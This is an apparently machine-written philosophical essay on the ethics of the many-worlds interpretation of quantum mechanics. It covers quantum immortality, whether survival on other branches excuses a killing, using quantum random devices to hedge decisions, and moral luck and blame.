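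1. If many-worlds is true, this person will have living successors on some branches and none on the others.
2. Nobody experiences being dead, so the only experiences ahead are those of the living successors.
3. When judging what is good or bad for this person, only what their successors experience counts.
4. Therefore the fatal branches don't count, and the event is no worse for this person than certain survival.

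Some people extend this to every cause of death, since there is a tiny chance of surviving almost anything. They call the result quantum immortality.

The physicist Euan Squires published a version of the quantum suicide thought experiment in 1986, and Tegmark made the idea famous in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997), which a journal printed the following year. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) treats the two versions as independent. Tegmark was looking for a way to test many-worlds. If there is only one world, someone who survived ten rounds, each with a 50% chance of death, would have beaten odds of about 1,000 to 1. Many-worlds guarantees that some successor survives all ten. But other people would see a death on almost all branches, so the survivor could never convince anyone else. Tegmark later concluded that a person in this position should expect only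 the ordinary chance of survival.

David Lewis defended the argument in a 2001 lecture, published in 2004 after his death. According to the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction*, he had believed since about 1960 that a person who is going to branch needs only one surviving successor. Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), reports that Lewis considered the conclusion a reason to wish many-worlds false, though not a reason to believe it false.

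Lewis warned that survival would mostly mean injury. Suppose an accident kills someone on branches of weight 0.9, injures them badly on branches of weight 0.09 and leaves them unhurt on branches of weight 0.01. Anyone who ignores the fatal branches should expect to be badly injured, because the injured successors have 0.09 ÷ 0.1 = 0.9 of the remaining weight. The damage would build up over many accidents and illnesses, so people who accept the argument should expect to live on in ever worse health and increasingly alone.

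There is good evidence that nobody is in this position. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, points out that if people went on experiencing life forever, nearly all of their experience would come after a normal lifespan, so finding oneself at an ordinary age would be extraordinary. Tegmark agreed that if the argument for quantum immortality were flawless, he "should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet", but replied that the argument requires death to be abrupt, and dying is usually gradual. Mallah doesn't think this matters, because one successor's slow fading adds no weight to the others, and the total weight of the fully conscious successors still shrinks.

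### Why a living successor does not cancel a death

An obvious alternative to premise 3 is that every outcome counts in proportion to its weight, whether or not the person has a successor to experience it. Papineau points out that, on this view, the event is as bad a prospect as a 50% risk of death in a single world, because half of the weight goes to an acceptable outcome and half to a terrible one.

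Papineau finds no good reason to prefer premise 3. He argues that people can care about things they will never experience, which counts against defending the premise on the grounds that only experiences have value. His example is a secret garden that he wants to flourish after his death, even if nobody ever enjoys it. Price similarly argues that decision theory would work just as well for short-lived creatures who never saw the results of their decisions. Papineau adds that premise 3 fails even for people who care only about their own experiences. If one future is valuable because it contains those experiences, a future without them is worth less, and people need only that comparison to choose between the two.

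Premise 2 is true but misleading. Lewis wrote that nobody should expect to experience being dead, because there is no such experience. *Expecting Immortality* (2007) suggests that people can instead expect to have no further experiences.

The philosopher Peter Lewis, who raised the argument in 2000 as a problem for a theory related to many-worlds, put the person's chance of survival at 100%, because no successor would find that they had died. Papineau considers this premature. A survivor can be certain afterward of having survived, but the person has to decide before the event, when the surviving branches have a weight of only 0.5. He accepts that the argument would work if branches existed only where there were minds to experience them. Most versions of Everett's theory don't include this assumption, and one that did would imply that there is no danger in destroying all conscious life.

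In his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*, Wallace objects that under the usual weighted rule, anyone who prefers certain life to certain death must also prefer to be alive in branches with more total weight. He also notes that people in a single world can't experience being dead either, yet should still expect to die. He admits that these objections aren't conclusive, because death is philosophically complicated.

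In an extract from his book *Something Deeply Hidden* on Literary Hub, Carroll asks people to imagine living in a single world where someone is about to kill them instantly and without warning. They would not be around afterwards to mind. Most people would still object, and Carroll thinks they are entitled to, because they are alive now and care about having a future. For the same reason, they can want all of their future selves across the branches to live long lives.

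He also gives an example about money. Before a spin measurement, a physicist would be wise to accept a deal that pays $1 million if the result is up and costs $1 if it is down. But if the result is already down when the offer arrives, the physicist has no reason to pay $1 so that a successor on another branch can be rich. Likewise, a life on another branch does not compensate a successor who is about to die.

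Mallah tests the argument by imagining a slower death. If the unlucky successor took several minutes to die, there would clearly be two people during that time, and the dying one wouldn't benefit from the other's good health. Afterward, the survivor would be in exactly the same condition as if the death had been instantaneous, so the speed of the death can't have made the outcome better. To think otherwise, Mallah says, one has to imagine a consciousness that follows a single path, selected at random from only those on which it continues, and nothing in many-worlds corresponds to this.

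### Three accounts of who survives

O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, argues that physicalists who want to add as little as possible to the quantum state can reject the argument for quantum immortality only if they accept extra claims about personal identity or value. He is mainly addressing these physicalists, among whom he counts Carroll and Wallace. His paper covers only idealised cases, in which death comes so suddenly that nobody is alive on a fatal branch without knowing which branch they are on.

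On Parfit's account, which Greaves also uses, there are no facts about identity beyond the physical and psychological ones, and all the successors continue the original person equally well. O'Brien uses a very similar view, the stage view, which comes from the philosopher Theodore Sider. It holds that "I" refers to a person at one moment, and that this momentary person will become each of the successors, although the successors are distinct from one another.

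David Lewis thinks of a person as a whole life made up of momentary stages. Two people can share their early stages and then separate, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. So if someone is going to branch into two, there are already two people before the branching. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), Lewis discusses Parfit's objection that this account fits common sense only by misdescribing the ordinary desire to survive.

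O'Brien first applies these accounts to the question of whether surviving such an event would be evidence for many-worlds. Papineau had denied that it would be in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004). As O'Brien explains Papineau's argument, a survivor learns "I survived", which is no more likely if there are many worlds than if there is one. O'Brien replies that on Parfit's account and the stage view, the survivor has learned nothing, because after a fatal event "I" can't refer to anyone but the survivor. A physicist who sees "up" after an ordinary spin measurement has learned something, because another successor sees "down".

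He concludes that Papineau needs both Lewis's account and a hidden fact about which of two exactly similar people the survivor was from the start. He also thinks Papineau would have to give up a popular explanation of why the constants of physics are suitable for life, which is that there are many universes with different constants and observers can only find themselves in the suitable ones. The philosopher Roger White rejects this explanation with the same reasoning that Papineau uses about survival.

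Both drawbacks seem avoidable. Lewis's two people differ in their later stages, just as the roads differ after the fork, so his account doesn't need a hidden essence. But it may not give anyone a reason to feel uncertain before the branching. Saunders and Wallace tried to use it that way, and Tappenden (2007), in *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis*, argues that the appeal of their idea is an illusion.

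Mallah reaches Papineau's conclusion without relying on any account of identity. Suppose 200 people in a population of 10 billion each face a 50% risk of death. About 100 will survive whether there is one world or many, so the chance of being one of these survivors is about 1 in 100 million either way. Finding oneself among them therefore favours neither theory. This argument does not extend to the constants of physics, because a universe with unsuitable constants contains no observers.

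The accounts affect how we describe a killing more than how bad we should think it is. On Lewis's account, the victim does not survive, because the person who dies and the person who lives were always different people. On the other two accounts, the person who existed before the branching has a living successor. But unless death coincides with the branching, that person also has a successor on the fatal branch, who loses a future of their own.

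### Whether rejecting the argument is costly

O'Brien distinguishes two questions people can ask when making decisions about the future, namely what will happen and in which futures they will find themselves. He accepts that the Born rule answers the first. The second, he says, concerns only branches with a living successor, just as the question of what home someone could give a child concerns only futures in which there is a child. He therefore revises premise 3 so that people ignore fatal branches only when assessing the value of their own experiences, and still consider the grief of others.

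O'Brien doesn't think the Deutsch–Wallace theorem can refute the revised premise, because the theorem takes the agent's values as given. Anyone who calls the premise irrational would need a further principle about what people ought to value, which he thinks fits awkwardly with such an austere physicalism.

But ignoring the fatal branches also changes how much the remaining branches count. Suppose a patient will recover fully on half of the weight, with a utility of 10, and have a limp on the other half, with a utility of 6. The average for the living successors is 8. Now add a hazard that kills the patient on 99% of the branches with a limp and leaves the few survivors there slightly worse off, at 5.9. The average becomes

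(0.5 × 10 + 0.005 × 5.9) ÷ 0.505 ≈ 9.96.

Someone who averages over living successors should therefore accept the hazard before the branching, much as a school could raise its average mark by expelling its weakest pupils. But the successors with a limp, following the same rule, would reject the hazard, since 5.9 is less than 6. This conflict violates the axiom of diachronic consistency. A defender of the revised premise could give up that axiom, as Price does, but would then have to justify doing so as well as defend a view about which outcomes have value.

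People can also reject the revised premise without calling it irrational, simply because they want to go on living across as much of the branch weight as possible. O'Brien accepts this option, but says it turns the dispute into a question about human psychology. He tries to answer that question with a story about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that destroys everything nearby without warning. In the story, people discover that their power stations should have been causing vacuum decay constantly for more than twenty years. They conclude that they are still alive only because some branches always survive. Shutting down the power stations would cause famine and war, so they keep them running and gradually stop worrying. Belief in quantum immortality spreads for "economic, social and psychological reasons", which O'Brien takes as a sign that it fits what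 people really care about.

The story is weak evidence for that. People who live below a volcano may also stop thinking about it, but this doesn't show that they are indifferent to being killed. The story also follows only the rare branches in which everyone survives. The people who wanted to shut down the power stations were right about what would happen in branches with nearly all of the weight. O'Brien acknowledges that his characters may be biased and that most of their successors are dead, but he doesn't think either point defeats his conclusion.

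Even if he is right, his argument doesn't excuse killing anyone else. It concerns what people should expect to experience themselves. Someone deciding whether to kill another person has to ask what will happen to that person, and O'Brien calls the Born rule "assuredly the correct rule" for such questions.

### What a killing takes away

Some people have nevertheless applied the argument to other people. The forum post *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* criticises a proposed game that would kill fifteen players and make another very rich. The game's proponent reasoned that the losers would live on in other branches. Mallah worries that believers might kill a very poor man on the theory that he would end up somewhere better. But the man's successors in other branches gain nothing from his death, and he can't move into their lives.

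On the deprivation account, death is bad for people because it deprives them of the good life they would otherwise have had. Suppose someone has 40 good years left and a quantum event kills them on branches of weight 0.5. The loss is

0.5 × 40 years + 0.5 × 0 years = 20 weighted years.

In a single world, a 50% risk of killing the same person means an expected loss of 20 years of life. The survivors in other branches therefore reduce the loss by exactly as much as a 50% chance of survival would. If the clinic's bystander also has 40 years left, the machine takes away 0.001 × 40 = 0.04 weighted years, or about 15 days. Someone who agrees with Price will count all 40 years as lost.

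A killing also harms the people who loved the victim. On the fatal branch they grieve as they would in a single world, because they can never meet or hear from the victim's surviving successors. Their counterparts on a branch where the victim survived have lost nobody, but they can't console the people grieving on the fatal branch.

If people have a right not to be killed, someone else's survival doesn't cancel it. Carroll compares a person's successors on different branches with identical twins, and killing one twin violates that twin's rights just as much when the other is healthy. If the person dies at the moment of branching, there may never be a separate successor on the fatal branch to hold the right. But the person who existed before the branching held it, and the killer has still destroyed part of the future that the right protected.

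Survival in other branches fully excuses a killing only if we ignore the branches where the victim dies. Suppose the victim had 40 years left and survives in branches with half the total weight. Averaging over only those branches gives (0.5 × 40) ÷ 0.5 = 40 years, the same as if there had been no killing. But we could do the same calculation for a 50% risk of death in a single world by leaving out the possibility that the victim dies. The premise would also excuse a painless killing in a single world, because if a future without the victim's experiences doesn't count, there is no objection to replacing the victim's remaining years with such a future.

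A defender could reply, as O'Brien does to Wallace, that death ends experience in a single world, whereas in many-worlds experience continues on some branch. The excuse then depends on Lewis's claim that one surviving branch is enough, which makes the weight of the surviving branches irrelevant. A killer who left the victim alive on one billionth of the weight would have done them no harm, and almost any murder leaves at least a remote possibility of survival. The defender's reply therefore excuses nearly all painless murder in many-worlds, though not in a single world.

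Lewis did accept one killing of this sort. In a 1998 draft of his lecture, he recalled a story about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter but actually made a copy of each customer at the destination and killed the original. The University of Manchester quotes his verdict that, if the killing involved no unpleasantness, this "wasn't very nefarious at all". He left the passage out of the final version.

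Someone who agrees with Lewis about the company can still object to killing a person on some branches. For each customer who sets out, one arrives, who exists only because the company made a copy. Mallah agrees that nobody would need to fear vanishing if a copy appeared elsewhere at the same moment. But killing someone on branches with half the total weight doesn't create a replacement. The survivor on the other branches would have existed anyway and has no more weight than before, so the total weight of the branches on which the person is alive falls from 1 to 0.5.

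### Killings that do not depend on a quantum event

These calculations assume that a quantum event decides whether the victim dies, which is not true of most killings. If Wallace is right that reasoned decisions mostly don't branch, a murderer who has decided to kill somebody will do so on nearly all the branches that follow. The victim may well be alive on other branches, but most of those split off before the murder.

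Suppose a storm on Monday keeps a man at home in branches with half the total weight, while clear weather in the other half lets him leave town. On Tuesday, somebody murders the man who stayed. If he had 40 years left, then by Monday's weights the murder destroys 20 weighted years and leaves the other 20 to the man who left. But the murderer's decision on Tuesday affects only the branches that follow from it, and in those the victim loses all 40 years. The man who left would have had his years whatever the murderer did, so they don't count in the murderer's favor, any more than the life of the victim's brother abroad would.

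In Larry Niven's 1968 story "All the Myriad Ways", people ignore this difference. They learn that every decision goes every possible way across different worlds, and a wave of senseless crimes and suicides follows. Lewis was confident that there are branches in which people survive, but he rejected the story's suggestion that its characters should be indifferent to what happens to them.

After an ordinary murder attempt, the victim may survive in a few branches because the attempt fails in some unlikely way. If those branches have a total weight of one in a million, the victim loses 39.99996 weighted years instead of 40. A one in a million chance of survival in a single world would reduce the expected loss by the same amount.

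## Letting a quantum random device make the choice

If Wallace is right that reasoned decisions mostly don't branch, a person who wants both options to happen can't rely on deliberation. They can let a quantum event decide instead, and a smartphone app called Universe Splitter is designed for this. According to the App Store's *Universe Splitter* page, users type in two actions, such as accepting a job offer and turning it down, and press a button. The app contacts a device in Geneva that sends photons at a partly silvered mirror. Each photon passes through the mirror on one branch and bounces off it on another, as the blog post *Apps to randomize your world some using quantum physics* (2009) explains. One successor then reads that they should take the job, and another reads that they shouldn't.

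In *Many worlds, many selves*, the philosopher Emily Qureshi-Hurst describes using such an app to decide whether to take a job hundreds of miles from her friends and family in Oxford. She wished she could both take it and refuse it. "Spin up" would mean accepting and "spin down" declining, and both lives would go ahead. She turned the job down in this universe, but likes to think that another Emily took it.

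She might have had such a counterpart without the app. In Powell's *Endless Versions of You in Endless Parallel Universes*, Sean Carroll says that decisions don't make worlds branch, but an event in someone's brain might. He says people would then interpret the results as different decisions. Nobody knows how much weight such branches have. A quantum device puts each option on branches of known weight, which matters if a moral rule limits that weight.

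### Pseudo-random numbers

Most computer programs that produce random numbers start from a seed, such as the time of day, and calculate the numbers from it by a fixed rule. The numbers look random, but once the program has its seed, it will produce the same ones on nearly every later branch. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* contrasts these programs with quantum generators, which give different numbers on different branches.

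In *Apps to randomize your world some using quantum physics*, a physicist argued, mostly for fun, that a pseudo-random app he had written also splits the universe, because reading a clock is a physical measurement. A reader replied that the app would cause only one split, when it set the seed.

An unknown digit of π is like the pharmacist's unlabelled bottle. *Quantum immortality*, a forum post, points out that a guess at the tenth digit is either right on every branch or wrong on every branch. If Qureshi-Hurst had decided to take the job only if that digit was even, she might not have known what she would do, but nearly all her successors would have done the same thing.

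### Sticking to the result

Even with a quantum device, both lives go ahead only if each successor follows the instruction. Wallace discusses a case that the philosopher Adam Elga raised in a 2004 seminar. A student prefers physics to history, but would most like to study physics on half of the branches and history on the other half. Wallace asks what would stop the successor who gets history from switching to physics, since switching wouldn't hurt the successor already studying physics. If he switches, the device achieves nothing. If the student arranges beforehand to prevent the switch, he is in conflict with his successor, which violates diachronic consistency.

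The successor might be happy to stay in history because the device chose it. Wallace says this student values "history after the device chose it" more than "physics against the device's choice", and decision theory can treat these as different rewards. But a student in a single world who finds it comforting to let a coin decide has the same preference, so the preference doesn't depend on another successor studying physics.

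### Killing by lottery

Suppose a man has 100 enemies and accepts a rule against any act that kills somebody on branches with a total weight above 0.01. He can't simply shoot them. Instead, each morning he reads a quantum device with 100 equally weighted results, having decided to shoot one particular enemy if it shows 37 and otherwise to leave that enemy alone for good. Each morning's plan kills on branches of weight 0.01, which is within the limit. After 100 mornings, the branches on which he has killed at least one person have a total weight of

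1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The clinic could also exceed a limit by running its machine repeatedly. The man's plan is more troubling because his rule forbids shooting people, yet the device seems to turn a shooting into a permissible risk.

The plan fails if he applies the rule again after reading the device. If it shows 37, he still has to pick up the gun. Shooting would now kill his enemy on nearly all the branches that follow, so the weight is close to 1 and the rule forbids shooting. He doesn't plan to shoot anyone on the other 99 results, so he will never kill anyone this way.

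The limit applies to weights measured from his present branch, so he can't defend the shooting by replying that it still has a weight of only 0.01 measured from before he read the device. With a pseudo-random device, he wouldn't even have this excuse. If its seed already determined that it would show 37, his plan was going to result in a killing on nearly every branch, and he would have broken the rule without knowing it.

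He could avoid the later decision by wiring the gun to the device. Pressing the button would then be his only act, and it would kill on branches of weight 0.01. The rule permits running a clinic machine with the same fatal weight, so if only weight matters, it permits this too. But he presses the button in order to kill someone. Anyone who accepts a limit on the weight of killing therefore also needs a ban on trying to kill, however small the weight.

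This trick works on any rule with a cut-off if people apply the rule only beforehand. With the figures Barrington uses to illustrate Filtered Maximization, for example, a plan to kill on branches of weight 0.0001 just passes. Applying a rule to whole plans would stop the man from going through his list of enemies, but might still let him use the device once. To prevent that, the rule would also have to reject any plan that includes a forbidden act.

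The device doesn't help an agent who multiplies the badness of killing by its weight. Suppose an enemy's death would bring the agent benefits worth 1 million, while a killing counts as −50 million. Shooting the enemy is worth −49 million and leaving him alone is worth 0. If the device selects shooting with weight 0.01, letting it decide is worth 0.01 × −49 million = −490,000, which is worse than leaving him alone. After 100 readings the total is −49 million, the same as for one ordinary murder.

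### Spreading a bet across branches

People might also use a quantum device as a hedge. Suppose a government has two policies for preventing a catastrophe. One will work on every branch and the other on none, but nobody knows which is which. If the government picks one itself, it has a 1/2 chance of failing on every branch. If a quantum device picks, the right policy goes ahead on branches with half the total weight. The expected weight of success is 0.5 in both cases.

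*Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (2022), a post on the blog Measure is unceasing, proposes using a quantum device to make important choices as a protection against human extinction. If two branches each had an independent 50% risk of extinction, the chance that at least one survived would be 75%. The choice has to be important enough to make the risks on different branches less alike. Choosing the colour of a house this way wouldn't help, because an asteroid, a pandemic or AI would threaten both branches equally. The post suggests randomising a funder's decision about whether to invest in the AI company OpenAI, and mentions that a student programme called ESPR had already used quantum chance to decide some admissions.

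An agent who cares only about the expected weight of success has no reason to use the device. But suppose the agent values success by the square root of its total weight, so that the first half of the weight matters more than the second. Picking a policy outright is then worth

0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5,

while using the device is worth √0.5, or about 0.71.

| Choice | Expected weight of success | Chance of success on at least half of the weight | Value with square roots |
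|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one policy outright | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Use the device when exactly one policy works | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Use the device when each policy has an independent 1/2 chance of working everywhere | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The hedge depends on the same policy being right on every branch. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* objected that if quantum chance decides whether a policy works, it will already work on some branches without the device. The commenter then gave an artificial case in which the hedge might help. A quantum coin selects one of two numbers, each a million bits long, and humanity is destroyed if the selected number is the product of exactly two primes. Nobody knows whether either number is such a product, but the answer is the same on every branch. Humanity is more likely to survive on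 some branch if the coin chooses the number than if every branch uses the same one.

The real world is probably not much like this. The commenter thought quantum noise in people's brains would change important decisions within years, and passed on a friend's suggestion that it also affects how parents' DNA recombines, so that different people are born on different branches. The post's author argued that some risks might still be hard to escape, just as small chance events probably wouldn't have prevented the industrial revolution. But Measure is unceasing now has a note saying the author is less excited about the idea, partly because there are so many branches that the device is extremely unlikely to decide whether at least one survives.

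This objection defeats the proposal for someone who only wants humanity to survive on at least one branch. It matters less to the agent who uses square roots. If the wrong policy succeeded on one millionth of the weight, that success would be worth only √0.000001 = 0.001. Picking a policy outright would still be worth about 0.5, and using the device about 0.71.

### Whether it is reasonable to want success somewhere

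Kent describes a "future self elitist", who cares mainly that the best possible version of themselves exists somewhere. He thinks this attitude is coherent in many-worlds because that version will be real, even if the same attitude would look peculiar in a single world. He also describes agents who, like the agent who uses square roots, care about how outcomes are distributed across branches. The usual axioms rule out the elitist's preferences, but Kent considers it dogmatic to call those preferences irrational.

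Two analogies in the forum discussion support the hedge. A perfect duplicate of the *Mona Lisa* might be worth less than the original, so perhaps a second surviving branch is worth less than the first. Someone whose family was in danger might care about how many of them survived, but also care a little about whether at least one did.

The family analogy is weaker than it looks because a surviving relative can remember the others and raise their children, while people on a surviving branch can do nothing for those on a failing one. Wallace described to Wiblin and Harris a game in which 1,000 people can each pay $1, and everyone gets $100 if at least 800 of them pay. He said no such game is possible between branches, because a reward can't depend on what happens across all of them. He was discussing a different problem in decision theory, but the point also applies here. Failure on half of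 the branches, by weight, doesn't make success any more beneficial to the people on the other half.

Even if humanity's survival has a value beyond its benefits to particular people, the device guarantees failure on half of the weight as well as success on the other half. A forum commenter imagined being unsure whether speeding up AI research would cause a 98% risk of catastrophe or prevent one. Letting a quantum coin decide guarantees that at least 40% of the weight survives, but it also roughly doubles the chance that at least 40% suffers catastrophe. If humanity's survival somewhere is good in itself, its extinction somewhere seems bad in itself. An agent who also subtracts the square root of the failing weight gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for picking a policy and 0.71 − 0.71 = 0 for using the device, so the device loses its advantage.

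Wallace's question about sticking to the result also applies to this hedge. Suppose a successor gets policy A. If they consider only their own branch, A still has a 1/2 chance of failing everywhere, so by the square-root rule they should use the device again. Their successors would face the same choice, and nobody would ever carry out a policy. They will stick with A if they also count the branch where their counterpart is carrying out policy B. Using the device again would then leave A on 0.25 of the original weight and B on 0.75, which is worth 0.5 × √0.25 + 0.5 × √0.75 ≈ 0.68, less than the 0.71 from sticking with A.

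So the hedge works only for people who keep counting branches they can no longer affect. Wallace's axiom of state supervenience rules out counting them, because it makes an agent's preferences depend only on the state of their own branch. Someone who supports the hedge but condemns the man with 100 enemies also has to explain why the branches that man has left behind shouldn't count in his favour.

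If both policies are equally promising, people on the failing branches have little reason to object to the device, since picking a policy outright would have given them the same prospects. They have a stronger complaint if the government had reason to prefer one policy. Suppose it is 70% confident that A is the one that works. Choosing A outright gives an expected weight of success of 0.7. An agent who uses square roots does best by setting the device to choose A on about 0.84 of the weight and B on the other 0.16, which has a value of 0.76. But the expected weight of success falls to

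0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.16 ≈ 0.64.

People on the branches that get B must live with a policy their government expected to fail, so that humanity is guaranteed to succeed on another branch they can never reach. Qureshi-Hurst likes the idea of living both lives, but she argues that preventing one person's suffering must take precedence over another's happiness. By that standard, the government should choose A on every branch.

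## Blame and luck when an act has every possible result

Two drivers, both late for work, run the same red light at the same speed. A pedestrian steps out in front of one of them and dies, while the other meets nobody. The drivers made the same choice, and neither controlled where the pedestrian was. Yet most people would blame the driver who killed someone more, and the law treats manslaughter as much worse than reckless driving.

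Thomas Nagel used reckless drivers as an example in a 1979 essay on what he and Bernard Williams called moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains the puzzle with the Control Principle, under which we may judge people only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors within their control. If the principle is right, two people deserve the same judgement when they differ only in factors beyond their control. Nagel called the drivers' luck "resultant luck". He also described luck in people's circumstances, in their character and in the earlier causes of their choices.

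If many-worlds is true, the example needs only one driver. Suppose that whether the pedestrian steps out depends on quantum chance, and that it happens on branches with a total weight of 1 in 1,000. The driver then has some successors who have killed somebody and others who arrive at work without incident, and all of them remember making the same decision. With two separate drivers, we might suspect that the one who killed somebody was a little less attentive, but we can't suspect this of the successors because they were a single driver until the crossing.

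The drunk driver in Wallace's example, who got home without incident, has unlucky counterparts too. Wallace told 80,000 Hours that thinking about these counterparts might make such a person much more averse to risk. He hadn't noticed this change in himself, and thought that anyone who reasons clearly about unlikely disasters should already be very worried about them. His remark is about what the driver should do next time, but it also raises the question of how much blame the driver deserves for the trip that went well.

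### Whether luck in results disappears

Many-worlds might abolish luck in results. Everyone who runs the light at the same risk produces the same spread of results, killing somebody in branches with one thousandth of the total weight and nobody in the rest, so no driver avoids killing by luck. We could then keep the Control Principle and still believe that killing someone is worse than merely endangering them.

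But this works only for luck that comes from quantum chance. If a child was already standing behind a parked van when the driver decided to run the light, nearly all the driver's successors will hit the child. At an identical crossing with nobody behind the van, almost none of another driver's successors will hit anyone. Two drivers with equal reason to expect a death can therefore produce very different results across the branches because of something neither controls.

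Luck in circumstances also remains, because it comes before a choice, and many-worlds can cancel out only the luck that follows one. Nagel discusses people who collaborated with the Nazis but might have led exemplary lives if their companies had transferred them to Argentina in 1929. Perhaps some of them have counterparts on other branches who did move. But those branches separated before the collaborator chose to do anything wrong, so unlike the driver's successors, he and his counterpart in Argentina have no guilty choice in common.

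The philosopher Robert Hartman argues that it is unstable to accept some kinds of moral luck and reject others. If fairness rules out luck in results, he thinks, it must also rule out luck in circumstances and character, which leads to scepticism about responsibility. Someone who believes in many-worlds can avoid this argument, because they can deny luck in results by saying that the drivers' results are the same, without appealing to fairness. They still have to decide, without help from many-worlds, whether the collaborator deserves more blame than the man in Argentina.

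Another possible view is that luck remains as a fact about which branch a successor is on. A court sees only one of the driver's successors, either one who killed a pedestrian or one who didn't. Because both came from the same decision, it is hard to defend blaming the first more, though it may seem obvious that he deserves it. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how many things a person is to blame for from how much blame they deserve. On his view, a murderer is responsible for a death and someone who shoots and misses is not, but they can be equally blameworthy. Likewise, the successor who killed a pedestrian might be to blame for more things than the one who didn't, without deserving more blame.

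### Blame in proportion to weight

Daniel G. (2017), in *The Case for Quantum Morality*, a post on an MIT blog, describes a madman who rolls two quantum dice and will release his captive only if both are sixes. One successor of the captive watches him roll double six more than a thousand times in a row. Daniel G. asks whether we should punish the madman for attempted murder or for all the people he killed in other worlds.

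He then changes the rules so that the madman kills only if a thousand rolls all come up double six. The fatal branches now have a total weight below 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁶. Driving to work is more likely to kill someone, and we don't punish people for driving to work, so he asks whether the madman's punishment should be proportional to the number of worlds in which he kills.

Using the weight of branches instead of their number would make the proposal well defined. But it would also imply that a careful commuter who kills somebody on branches of weight 10⁻⁷ deserves far more blame than this madman. The commuter has a good reason to drive and is trying not to hurt anyone, whereas the madman has set up a possible killing for its own sake. Weight can make one reckless act worse than an otherwise similar one. For example, running a red light outside a school is worse at home time than at midnight. But blame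 also depends on what people intended and why they took the risk.

It also matters whether we use the actual weight of the branches where harm occurs or the weight the person had reason to expect. The driver who hit the child behind the van caused a death on almost every branch, but had no more reason to expect one than the driver at the empty crossing. If blame depends on the weight of harm a person had reason to expect, the two drivers are equally to blame. People who deny that luck in results affects blame already say the same about probabilities in a single world.

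### Guilt for deaths on other branches

A driver who ran the light and hurt nobody may come to believe in many-worlds and wonder whether to feel guilty about the pedestrian. In *Fission theories of Original Guilt*, Effingham (2022) considers how people today could be guilty of Adam's sin, and assumes that everyone who results from a split is responsible for what the original person did. He thinks that if he murdered someone and then divided like an amoeba, both resulting Effinghams would deserve punishment. By the same reasoning, all the driver's successors are to blame for running the light.

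Whether they are all to blame for the death is less clear. Effingham finds it very plausible that a person can be guilty of what another agent does only if that person could have prevented it earlier. The lucky successor could have prevented the death on the other branch by stopping, provided that this successor counts as the person who was at the wheel. But the driver couldn't have prevented a murder by a counterpart whose branch split off ten years ago. Under this condition, people would be answerable for the results of their own choices on any branch, but not for everything their counterparts do.

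The forum post *If physics is many worlds does ethics matter* quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice to treat every world outside one's own future as part of a "generalized past", which is no more one's responsibility than the twelfth century. But the reason we aren't to blame for the twelfth century is that we did nothing to cause it, not that it is over. Someone who killed a pedestrian last year can't change that, but should still feel guilty. Similarly, the lucky driver can no longer affect the branch where someone died, but did help to bring it about.

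That doesn't mean the reckless driver should feel as guilty as someone who has killed a person on their own branch. Every careful driver has also killed somebody on branches of tiny weight, so if each such death called for full guilt, nobody could drive with a clear conscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two careful drivers, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road. We might expect them to react differently, but we are reluctant to blame either more than the other. Careful drivers have done nothing wrong, so they needn't feel guilty about remote branches. The reckless driver has done wrong, and should probably feel what a thoughtful person in a single world would feel after a near miss. The main difference is that, under many-worlds, the reckless driver can't take comfort in saying that no harm was done.

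### Punishing the unlucky successor

Courts in the United States usually punish murder more severely than attempted murder. The Model Penal Code, a set of proposals for American criminal law, recommends punishing at least some attempts as severely as the completed crimes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal who is just as dangerous and wicked should get a lighter sentence because the intended harm happened not to occur.

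Say a driver who kills a pedestrian gets ten years in prison, while one who only runs the light gets none. Across the branches, the driver's successors receive

0.001 × 10 years + 0.999 × 0 years = 0.01 years,

or about 3.7 days. A court could produce the same weighted amount by imprisoning every successor for 3.7 days. David Lewis suggested in 1989 that punishing failed attempts more lightly works like a lottery, in which everyone who takes the same risk faces the same chance of a heavy sentence. In many-worlds, some successors serve the ten years and others go free. Sean Carroll writes in his Lit Hub extract that people on different branches don't share one another's experiences or rewards, and presumably they don't share prison sentences either. The successor in prison can fairly complain about bearing the whole punishment for a decision that the others also remember making.

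Some reasons for treating the successors differently don't depend on how much blame they deserve. The pedestrian's family needs compensation only on the branch where the pedestrian dies. A death is also evidence that the driving was dangerous, which matters because courts rarely know the branch weights. These reasons support making the unlucky driver pay damages more strongly than they support a ten-year prison sentence.

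Another problem with punishing the madman for deaths on other branches is that courts there can already punish him for them, so he would be punished again for the same killings on every branch where the captive survived. In the original version of the story, each roll kills the captive on branches with a total weight of 35/36. That weight is enough to justify a severe sentence for attempted murder without counting deaths on other branches.

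### Whether the guilty person still exists

All of this assumes that the person who acted still exists to be blamed. Emily Qureshi-Hurst, who wrote *Many worlds and moral responsibility*, doubts this because she thinks responsibility requires a continuing self as well as a free choice. In an essay for Aeon, she imagines knocking over her grandmother. If she slipped, she caused the injury but isn't morally responsible for it. If she pushed her grandmother in a rage, she is responsible. If her identical twin did the pushing, it would be wrong to punish Qureshi-Hurst.

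Her argument about the self uses Parfit's cases of people who split in two. The driver who killed someone and the driver who didn't are different people, since one is at the scene of an accident and the other is at work. The original driver can't be identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other. There is no good reason to identify the original driver with only one of them, so the original driver is neither and no longer exists. In *The Many Worries of Many Worlds* (2023), Qureshi-Hurst remarks that punishment for past crimes makes no sense unless personal identity persists. Since branching never stops, no one who committed a crime would still exist by the time of the trial.

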